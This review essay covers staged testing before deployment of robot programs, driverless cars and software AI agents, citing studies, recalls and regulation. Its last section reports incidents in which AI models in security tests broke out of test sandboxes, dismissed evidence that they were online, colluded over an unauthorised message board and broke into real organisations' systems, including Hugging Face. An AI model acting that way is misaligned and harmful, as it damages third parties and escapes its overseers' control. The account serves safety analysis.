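With the frozen library, a real arm succeeded in 78.75% of 80 trials, ranging from 95% for picking and placing to 50% for putting an object in a drawer. Without the library, the same model and arm succeeded in 27.5%. In simulation, the same library and model succeeded on 55.3% of a set of long, unfamiliar tasks. The real and simulated tasks were different, so these results can't measure the sim-to-real gap.

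Only the library is frozen, but a language model still writes a new program for each task on the real robot. GPT-5.6 Sol built the library and GPT-6 Astra used it on the arm, so the Governor's tests covered neither the final programs nor the model that wrote them.

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from one recorded demonstration of a task on a real robot and rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator. A coding agent practises the task there and revises its program, keeping a revision only if it beats the old program on object layouts set aside for this comparison. The real robot then runs the frozen program without a language model.

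Before practice begins, another gate checks the simulator. It replays the recorded arm commands to see whether the simulated gripper picks up the same objects, and compares the objects' outlines with those in the real images. Sun and colleagues tested this gate by planting errors in the rebuilt scenes. It flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that made a working skill fail and none of the six correct scenes. It also flagged 21 scenes whose errors had little effect on the skill, and it can't detect wrong object weights or friction.

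One planted error shows why a team needs such a gate. The simulated table was 2 cm too low, but a cup-stacking program happened to release the cups at the right height and succeeded in 98% of practice runs, so the agent saw almost nothing to correct. The resulting programs succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time in the correct scene.

The final programs ran on four robots, three of which had received no demonstration of their own:

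| Robot | Simulated success | Real successes |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer (gave the demonstrations) | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 84% on the same four tasks | 13 of 40 (33%) |

For two of the robots, Sun and colleagues also recreated the layout of each real trial in the simulator and ran the same program. The outcomes agreed in 95% of trials on xTrainer and 90% on LIFT2. The LIFT2 result is more impressive because always predicting success would have been right in only 61 of its 80 trials, and the simulator was right in 72. With only eight disagreements, the simulator must have reproduced at least 11 of LIFT2's 19 real failures. On xTrainer, always predicting success would have been right in 73 of 80 trials, and the simulator was right in 76. A simulator has to predict individual failures before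 it can replace real trials of a skill that already works well.

The humanoid failed mostly because its balance controller shifts the body whenever the arms move, while the simulation held the lower body still. Neither gate could detect this mismatch. Replaying the demonstration couldn't reveal it because the demonstration came from a different robot. A small set of real trials did reveal it, including 27 failed attempts at stacking cups and similar tabletop tasks.

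Both systems' gates seem to help, though the evidence comes from simulation. Without the Governor, success on the long tasks fell from 56.3% to 43.0%. Without the separate layouts, the coding agent in RESET still learned to put a mug in a box but never learned to open a drawer, while the full system opened the drawer 98% of the time. Neither group ran rejected versions on a real robot, so the experiments don't show how many real failures the gates prevented or how many good revisions they rejected. The gates also checked task success but not force or speed.

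## The record of driverless vehicles

Driverless cars have taken staged testing much further into the real world than any robot laboratory has. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 cars, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by AFP (2026). By the end of that year, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to company disclosures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These cars work in public, so journalists, school districts and regulators sometimes find faults that the earlier stages missed.

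### One launch in the San Francisco Bay Area

In July 2025, three companies announced a joint robotaxi programme. Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the electric cars, and Uber will offer the rides. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (2026) and Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) describe these steps:

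1. From December 2025, the cars drove on public roads with a person at the wheel.
2. Nuro also ran large-scale simulations and sent empty cars around a closed course in Las Vegas, where they met crossing pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way.
3. In May 2026, California gave the programme a permit to test on public roads without a driver.
4. On 24 November 2026, the companies announced the start of driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale.
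5. Uber's employees will soon be the first passengers.
6. The public should be able to book rides in the first quarter of 2027.

The companies had California's permit for six months before they used it, so the permit didn't delay the driverless tests. The public launch, once planned for late 2026, has also been postponed. Nuro's chief operating officer said the company needed to refine the product and complete the final permits. A delay like this may mean that a verification stage held back a system that wasn't ready, or only that cars and paperwork arrived late.

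More than 100 cars are available for the driverless stage. If each drives 100 miles a day until the end of March 2027, together they would cover about 1.3 million miles. If they had no crashes over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3 crashes per million miles, slightly more than the 1.9 reported crashes per million that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The upper bound on the death rate would be about 200 times the human rate.

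The driverless tests can therefore expose common faults, such as a car that blocks a junction every few days, but they can't show that the service is as safe as a human driver. At the same daily distance, even 2,000 cars would need almost four years to cover the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. The companies have to base most of their confidence about serious crashes on the simulations, the closed course and the miles driven with a person at the wheel.

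Miles driven under human supervision are hard to interpret because, when the supervisor takes over, nobody learns what the car would have done next. A company can replay the moment in simulation, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### The same steps in Detroit and Denver

Waymo follows a similar order in each new city. Its staff map the streets, then supervise the cars from the driver's seat, and later let them drive with no one in that seat. Employees ride before the public does. Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, reported the start of the driverless tests in Detroit in early October.

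| Launch | Cars on the road with a person at the wheel | Driverless tests | Public rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Denver | September 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| Waymo, Detroit | November 2025 | October 2026 | No date announced |
| Nuro, Lucid and Uber, Bay Area | December 2025 | November 2026 | Planned for early 2027 |

All three supervised stages lasted about ten or eleven months. This is surprising because Waymo came to Denver and Detroit with a long driverless record from other cities, while the Nuro, Lucid and Uber programme was new. One explanation is that Denver and Detroit have hard winters, so a shorter stage could have missed the snow. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, Waymo's miles in Phoenix count as evidence for Detroit only to the extent that the company can be confident that Detroit is no harder to drive in.

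CBS News' *Waymo enters second phase of testing in Denver* calls Denver the company's only test city with regular snow and ice. Waymo says it has also tested in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. But it removed the people from its Detroit cars in October, so those cars will first drive in Detroit snow after they have moved to the driverless stage.

Denver's public opening was also delayed. Waymo had originally planned it for early 2026, according to Westword's *No-mo drivers* (2026). When the company removed the drivers, it limited the cars to certain neighbourhoods and allowed only employees as passengers. Employees aren't a random sample of customers, since they may know how to call for help and are less likely to do something the designers didn't foresee.

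### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo's method dates back to at least 2020, when *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described a readiness review before each approval, followed by monitoring to check whether the cars met the measures the approval was based on.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of Waymo's safety case. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's has a single top-level goal, the "absence of unreasonable risk". Under that goal, the company assesses three categories of hazard: *architectural* hazards from the system's design and components, *behavioural* hazards from how the car drives, and *in-service operational* hazards from running a ride service (Waymo, 2023).

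The acceptance criteria for behavioural hazards account for how severe a conflict could become and what part the car played in it, so that a drop in minor collisions need not hide a rise in serious injuries.

Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out guidelines for approving a system for deployment. A company estimates the risk that would remain if it deployed the system, then checks the estimate against data from after deployment. Waymo (2025) says that it uses twelve criteria, which cover the system's requirements, its performance in the particular place and type of service, known risks, and the monitoring that should catch new ones. It argues that it needs this many because no single measure or method can establish the safety of a driverless car.

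Waymo's use of twelve criteria seems right, since each stage of testing misses some problems. But twelve criteria give a company more room for judgement than one threshold does, and Waymo admits that the industry hasn't agreed on how to make the case that a vehicle is safe. An outsider can judge the method best by its forecasts. If the estimates of remaining risk are sound, the cars should crash about as often as predicted, with few serious surprises.

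### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

On average crash rates, Waymo's record is very good. These are the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Driving covered | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million miles | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims, all human drivers | 25.3 million miles | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
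| Insurance claims, drivers of the newest cars | The same 25.3 million miles | 86% fewer property-damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Four cities, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |

In its latest analysis, which Westword reported in July 2026, Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers in the same cities. By then the cars had driven over 220 million miles.

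The Insurance Institute's study matters because Waymo's own researchers, including Kusano, produced much of the earlier evidence. National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers* reports that the institute found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but its vehicles had driven too little there to support a conclusion.

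Such percentages are more precise when they are based on more crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 injury crashes over some distance and the driverless cars had 4. That is an 80% reduction, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 95%, even if the human rate is known exactly. If both counts were ten times larger, at 200 and 40, the interval would narrow to between 73% and 86%. So the injury figures probably reflect a large real difference, while the figures for a single city or a rare type of crash can be very rough.

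Underreporting of human crashes is a stronger objection than sample size. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, so researchers have to adjust the human crash rate upward. If the adjustment doubles that rate, a 68% reduction with it would be only 36% without it. People are more likely to report injury crashes, so comparisons of those crashes depend less on the adjustment, and they also show a larger difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

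Driverless car companies have to report even trivial collisions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US driverless cars had 5.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2025. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The first figure includes minor collisions, such as clipped mirrors, that human drivers would not report to the police, so the gap does not mean that driverless cars crash more than twice as often.

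By the same estimates, the incident rate fell by about 42% between 2024 and 2025, from 9.4 per million miles, but the number of incidents nearly doubled because the distance driven rose 3.3-fold. The mileage is a guess based on Waymo's share of the industry, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. (ADS stands for *automated driving system*.) Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, so these collisions should make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Researchers can use this method to study companies that keep their mileage secret. It can't show whether those companies are safe, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as common.

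Deaths remain the hardest outcome to assess. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, drivers would average about three deaths over 220 million miles, and would have none about 5% of the time. Waymo has therefore only just reached the distance at which even a death-free record could pass Kalra and Paddock's test at the 2022 rate. A fair benchmark would probably be stricter, because the national figure includes fast rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

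The miles were also driven by many versions of the software. Waymo's recall documents list releases on 20 August and 5 November 2025 and another update on 17 November. Miles driven by earlier versions are evidence about the current one only as far as the company can be confident that no update made the cars worse, and the school-bus fault described below suggests that one did.

### Stopping, then moving off again

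On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after some minor collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work.

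No reasonable amount of real driving would have revealed this fault before it hurt someone, because people are so rarely trapped under cars. A simulation or a closed-course test with a dummy could have revealed it, but only if the test continued after the collision. Tests that end at impact are designed as if the crash were the worst outcome, so they don't cover what the car does next.

Waymo's school-bus fault also appeared after the car had stopped. US drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that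 Austin's school district had documented 19 cases, including one in which a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the recall documents on the cause. Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, then drive on after a while because the software determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The danger came from how the software prioritized the rules for stopping and for keeping out of the way, each of which is reasonable on its own.

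This fault should have been much easier to find than Cruise's. The law is precise enough for a program to check compliance, so a falsification search could have looked for rollouts in which the car moved before the stop arm retracted. Each scenario only had to run long enough for the second rule to apply. Shadow execution might also have exposed the fault. The recall covered releases from 20 August onwards, which suggests that the earlier software behaved correctly. If so, running the two versions together would have shown the old one waiting and the new one proposing to go.

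The fault appeared in ordinary service instead, and people outside the company recorded it. By 20 November, Waymo's cars were committing 1.5 violations a week in Austin. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked the company to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours until it fixed the problem. After issuing the 20th citation on 1 December, the district released its videos. Nobody had been injured, so none of these violations would have appeared in a comparison of crash rates.

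Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and said that updates completed by 17 November had already made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. But in November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the updates. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

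That clean period is fairly strong evidence of a later improvement. It covers about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays, and at the old Austin rate there would have been about 30 citations in that time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the old rate, provided that the district catches violations as reliably as before and the cars meet as many buses. By the same arithmetic, the claim of December 2025 looks premature, because only a few weeks of school had passed since 17 November and the fix was a new version that needed its own evidence.

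NHTSA is separately investigating a collision in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### Floods, roadworks and a power cut

Waymo responded much faster after one of its empty cars drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026. The car had slowed down before entering the flooded stretch of road, which had a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps the same day. It began recalling all 3,791 affected vehicles four days later.

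Waymo responded quickly by restricting the conditions in which the cars could drive, which didn't require improving how the software handled floods. Such a restriction is often safer than an urgent change to the driving itself. A simulator could have revealed the fault if someone had thought to add impassable water. Supervised driving was less likely to reveal it, because floods are rare and a sensible person would have taken over before the car reached the water. The fault was discovered with little harm, since only one car was involved and it had no passengers, though that was partly luck.

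In June, Waymo recalled its vehicles again after at least 13 had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. This time it took the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. Closures are common enough that supervised freeway driving would include many, so that stage had a fair chance of exposing the fault. It may have missed the fault because the drivers intervened early, or because the closures differed from those in the tests. The number of vehicles involved also shows how a fleet repeats mistakes. Unlike a careless human driver, who doesn't make other drivers careless, a fault in shared software may lead every car to make the same error.

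Some problems appear only when many cars are present. During widespread power cuts in San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped in traffic. In a five-car trial, the same power cuts would have caused a few local hold-ups, and the team might reasonably have regarded stopping as the safe response. When a large fleet stops, it can block a city's streets. Developers could test for this by simulating the whole fleet together, since simulating one car at a time can't reveal it.

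### Tesla takes out its monitors

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. In early 2026 it announced rides without one. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes a video, posted by Joe Tegtmeyer, of a second car following a robotaxi. Tesla didn't confirm what the second car was for. If it carried a monitor, the arrangement was a stage between having a monitor in the robotaxi and having none. A person in a following car can see a problem and perhaps stop the robotaxi remotely, but can't grab the wheel.

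By August, Tesla's whole Austin fleet seemed to be driving without monitors, according to data that members of the public had collected (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early September, Tesla started carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026) reported a day later, in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, that NHTSA was in contact with the company.

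The production Cybercab has no steering wheel, so it cannot go through the usual stage of driving under human supervision with someone ready to take the wheel. Tesla can first test the same software in its ordinary Model Y, but the Cybercab's sensors, brakes and steering may perform differently. If so, the Model Y's record is evidence about a similar system and should be discounted as much as a record from another city.

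The available crash data aren't enough to determine how safe Tesla's robotaxi service is. For a long time, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the full versions. In two of the crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, a remote operator was driving. One operator drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a temporary barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Both cars had a monitor on board.

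Those two crashes belong in the service's safety record, even though the driving software didn't cause them. Companies rely on remote help as a safeguard when they remove the monitor, so remote help needs testing too. At other companies, remote staff mostly advise the software while it drives, which avoids the problem of steering a car through a delayed video link.

Tesla doesn't publish its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate its crash rate. By removing the monitors, Tesla showed that it considered the cars ready, but without the mileage or the criteria for that decision, outsiders have little reason to raise or lower their estimates of the cars' safety.

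### Permission before, investigation after

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, testing them without one, and *deployment*, which means operating them as a regular service. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Nuro, for example, holds a permit to test without a driver and another to carry passengers with a safety operator in the car. It still needs further permits before paying customers can ride without an operator. According to Infobae, Nuro is one of six companies that may test driverless cars on the state's public roads.

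The approvals apply to particular places and conditions, known as the *operational design domain*, and Waymo needs new ones to expand. In one filing, Waymo tells the Public Utilities Commission that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area on 21 November 2025, and attaches the map and the approval letter. An earlier filing for another expansion included a revised passenger safety plan. Such approvals limit how much exposure the company may add, but they are much less effective at controlling what the software does inside the approved area, since the school-bus fault arrived in a software update.

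NHTSA normally acts after a problem has occurred, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. All the Waymo recalls above followed violations or accidents on public roads.

A United Nations forum has now agreed on rules that combine the two approaches. The rules grew out of what the forum calls a *multi-pillar* method. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists the method's parts as a catalogue of scenarios, simulation, track tests, real-world tests, an audit, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Unlike the sequences for robots, the list does not include shadow execution or estimates from recorded data as separate parts, although a manufacturer could offer either as supporting evidence.

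Under the new rules, a manufacturer has to write a safety case, run an audited safety management system, and equip each vehicle to record safety-related events. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. A company therefore has to show why its simulator should be trusted, no matter how many simulated miles it reports. Oefinger and colleagues ask much the same of world models.

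According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the co-chair from Japan explained that the forum's rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This is sensible for software that changes every few weeks, and manufacturers would be tempted to train for a fixed list of scenarios. But the approach depends heavily on the inspectors' skill. An inspector who reads a persuasive safety case may not notice that none of its scenarios continues after the car has stopped.

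The required standard is at least that of an attentive and competent human driver. This is more demanding than most of the crash comparisons, which use a human average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, a fleet with 80% fewer than the average would have 60% fewer than attentive drivers. On those figures, Waymo would still comfortably meet the standard, but a fleet with only 40% fewer crashes than the average would not.

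The forum approved the rules in June 2026 in two versions. One falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The first isn't in force yet. Under the official notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object. Blocking it would therefore take 13 objections by the end of January 2027. Everyone who took part in the vote supported it, so adoption seems very likely. Even then, each country will still decide for itself whether to allow driverless vehicles on public roads (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

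The regulation could therefore take effect within weeks of the planned launch of the Nuro, Lucid and Uber service. It won't govern that launch, because the United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement, and its representative said the government would first publish the rules for public comment.

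## Staged release of software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and carries them out through software tools. Such an agent is easier to test than a car in one way, because developers can copy the systems it works on but can't copy a whole city. A bank, for example, can copy its customer database and let the agent make mistakes in the copy. However, the agent's commands also work on the real systems, so the test is harmless only if the agent can't reach those systems.

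### From invented cases to live customers

Suppose a bank's agent answers customers who ask where their new card is, and can order a replacement. These are the stages before wide release:

| Stage | What the agent works on | Closest robot stage | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed tasks | Invented cases in an isolated system | Simulation | Requests nobody thought to invent |
| Replay | Past conversations | Recorded-data evaluation | How customers would have answered the new agent |
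| Preview | Live requests, with every change held back | Shadow execution | Whether the change would have worked |
| Writes to a copy | Live requests, with changes made to a non-production copy | Digital twin fed with live data | Reactions of customers and outside systems |
| Small share of traffic | Real accounts of a few customers | Canary trial | Rare failures |

Like other open-loop tests, replay uses recorded inputs that don't change in response to the new agent. If the old agent asked for a street name and the new one asks whether the building has a concierge, the recorded reply won't fit the question. The team can have a second language model play the customer and respond to the new agent, but the simulated customer may be clearer or more patient than a real one.

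GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, separates the two middle stages. A workflow at first only writes reports. In *staged mode*, it also proposes changes, which people can review before allowing any of them. In *shadow evaluation*, it makes the changes, but on a non-production target. Shadow execution is closer to staged mode than to shadow evaluation, despite the similar name.

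GitHub recommends staged mode when the main risk is a bad decision, and shadow evaluation when the write itself could go wrong. A preview of the card agent might read "send a replacement to 14 Mill Road", and a reviewer can judge whether that is sensible. The preview wouldn't show that the ordering system rejects addresses with a flat number, or that two copies of the agent, one answering chat and one answering email, would each order a card for the same customer. Previews also distort longer tasks, because if the agent checks the account after its order was held back, it will find no order and may place another.

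For scoring, the guide also recommends that the team save the workflow's prediction when the workflow makes it, because the team may not be able to reconstruct it accurately from logs later. The team also shouldn't treat every later edit as a correction, since another program may have made it. The record should show who or what made the change and whether that source is trustworthy.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 sources on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or work in a closed loop, which can do more harm. It proposes defining each level of autonomy by the tools the agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the gates it can't bypass. An agent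 could then be allowed to draft changes long before it is allowed to apply them.

### A customer-support agent released to 1% of traffic

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users, and reports results from real customers. Each new version of an agent first had to do at least as well as the current one on real or simulated conversations. Nubank then released it to between 1% and 5% of traffic and watched satisfaction, errors, and how often the agent passed customers to a person. Each version of the agent that handles questions about card delivery started at 1%.

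The main measure of satisfaction was a net promoter score, which is the share of customers who would strongly recommend the service minus the share who would not. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without a person. These are the results of the live comparisons, in percentage points:

| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
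|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product questions | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

An agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing every difficult customer to a person. That can't explain most of these gains, because the self-service rate rose for four of the five agents. But the comparison with human experts probably makes the agents look better than they are, since the experts received the cases that the agents gave up on.

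The gains also don't measure the value of the release process. The first card-delivery agent could only look up general information and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track the card and order a new one, which would please customers no matter how carefully Nubank released them. Gupta and colleagues don't report confidence intervals for these gains. They also don't report how often an agent took a wrong action in a customer's account, so the results are much better evidence of usefulness than of safety.

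Results on test conversations predicted live results. The two card-delivery versions with the largest improvements in testing cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, while a version that barely improved in testing gained almost nothing. But Nubank had already dropped unpromising versions, so the comparison can't show how many good versions the gate rejected.

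The test scores came from *judges*, language models that read a conversation and decide whether the agent failed in a particular way. Nubank tuned the judges' instructions to agree with human analysts, but the judge that assessed whether the agent had checked the delivery data properly was still wrong in 27% of cases. If a judge has that error rate both when the agent failed and when it didn't, versions look more alike than they are. A real fall in failures from 30% to 20% would appear as a fall from 40.8% to 36.2%.

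Another judge, which checked how the agent verified customers' input, was right 88.9% of the time. Its test set was 30% of 90 conversations, or 27, so the judge was right in about 24. A judge that always gave the more common answer would have been right in 21. With so few conversations, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 98%.

Nubank also reduced the harm a mistake could do. Language models sometimes repeat a command when the first reply is unclear, so the company made its tools *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a command has no further effect. For example, if an agent orders the same replacement card twice, the customer gets only one.

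Changing the underlying model can break an agent even if its instructions stay the same. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, its agent stopped looking up customers' data before answering, because the instructions had never explicitly required it. Adding one instruction fixed the problem. Nubank runs the full set of tests before any change of model, but holds that changing one step of the instructions doesn't require retesting all the instructions. This exception is risky because the model processes the instructions together, so an edit to one part can change how it follows another.

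### Agents that change themselves

At Nubank, people decide what the next version should be. Some agents instead rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools in response to experience. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution for deciding which of these changes to keep:

1. The system freezes the proposed change. Any further edit creates a new candidate.
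2. It tests the candidate on fresh cases that played no part in creating it.
3. The candidate must beat the current version by a required margin on at least one main goal.
4. On each protected ability, it may lose no more than a set amount compared with a fixed reference version.
5. It must pass every mandatory check, such as a limit on which data it may read, regardless of its scores.
6. It then goes through a canary trial, during which it may not change itself.

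Testing every update against the same fixed reference prevents a slow decline. If each update were tested only against the previous version and could lose one point, 20 updates could lose 20 points without failing a test. If the team eventually wants a newer reference, that version needs its own test against the old one. If a candidate may score up to two points below the current reference, and each of three reference changes may lose up to one point, the total loss since the first reference can't exceed five points, as long as all the statistical bounds hold.

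Another problem is that an agent might change its style in a way that a judge likes without doing the task any better. Lonkar therefore requires a separate *calibration sample* for every candidate, in which a more trustworthy procedure, such as review by people who don't know which version they are reading, scores the same cases as the judge. The candidate has to meet the required margin with this lower bound on its gain:

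*d̄* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − *w̄* − √(8 ln(1/*e*)/*m*).

Here *d̄* is the average gain according to the judge on *n* test cases, and *w̄* is how much the judge overstated the gain on *m* calibration cases. The two square roots allow for chance, each with a permitted error probability of *e*. For candidate number *j* with *R* tests, *e* = 3α/(π²*j*²*R*). This shrinks fast enough as *j* grows that the chance of ever wrongly accepting a candidate stays below α, however many the agent proposes.

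Suppose the judge's scores show a gain of 15 points and calibration shows that this is 4 points too high. The best estimate is then 11 points. With α at 5%, two tests and 20,000 cases in each sample, the allowances for the first candidate are 2.2 and 4.4 points. Subtracting both from 11 gives a lower bound of 4.4 points, so the candidate fails if the required gain is 5. With 80,000 cases in each sample, the lower bound would be 7.7 points and the candidate would pass.

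Lonkar tested the procedure only in a statistical simulation, with random numbers in place of an agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns offered ten candidates, and on average half improved the main score by 25 points while the others lowered it by 10. The required gain was 5 points. When the judge overstated gains by 25 points, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, and the calibrated gate accepted none. This follows almost directly from the chosen numbers, since a 25-point overstatement makes a candidate that is 10 points worse look 15 points better. When the judge overstated gains by only 10 points, neither gate accepted a harmful candidate.

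In the simulation, with 5,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates, even though these candidates improved by five times the required amount. Lonkar's cautious formula requires about 17,000 test cases and 68,000 calibration cases for each of three tests when a first candidate exceeds the requirement by 10 points. If a person takes two minutes to review each calibration case, the review for one test takes over 2,200 hours. For comparison, Nubank's largest set of labelled conversations contained 888.

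Calibration also fails if its cases aren't typical. In another simulation, the judge overstated gains by 25 points, but by only 5 on the calibration cases. Even with 100,000 cases in each sample, the gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns.

Averages can hide rare disasters, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for them. For agents that can change records or trigger outside actions, Lonkar suggests that previews or human approval may be safer than a live canary trial, because rollback can't undo such actions.

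### Test environments that weren't isolated

A simulated robot arm can't hit anyone, but a software agent in a sandbox can affect outside systems if the sandbox has a way out. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 described tests that harmed outside organisations during stages that were meant to have no real-world effects.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic discovered the incidents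 in July by reviewing 141,006 runs, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across it in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had also tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

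OpenAI's case is more worrying for anyone who relies on a sandbox, because its models escaped one that its engineers had tested. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes security tests in July in which the models found previously unknown flaws in supporting software, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that should have worked separately also exchanged messages and helped each other.

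OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, agents caused an outage, and OpenAI repaired the affected software and resumed testing without understanding the wider problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out the May warnings and the agents' final week of activity inside OpenAI's network.

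The tasks encouraged the agents to look for a way out. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks are useful for testing whether an agent will stop, but they are dangerous if the environment can't contain an agent that keeps going.

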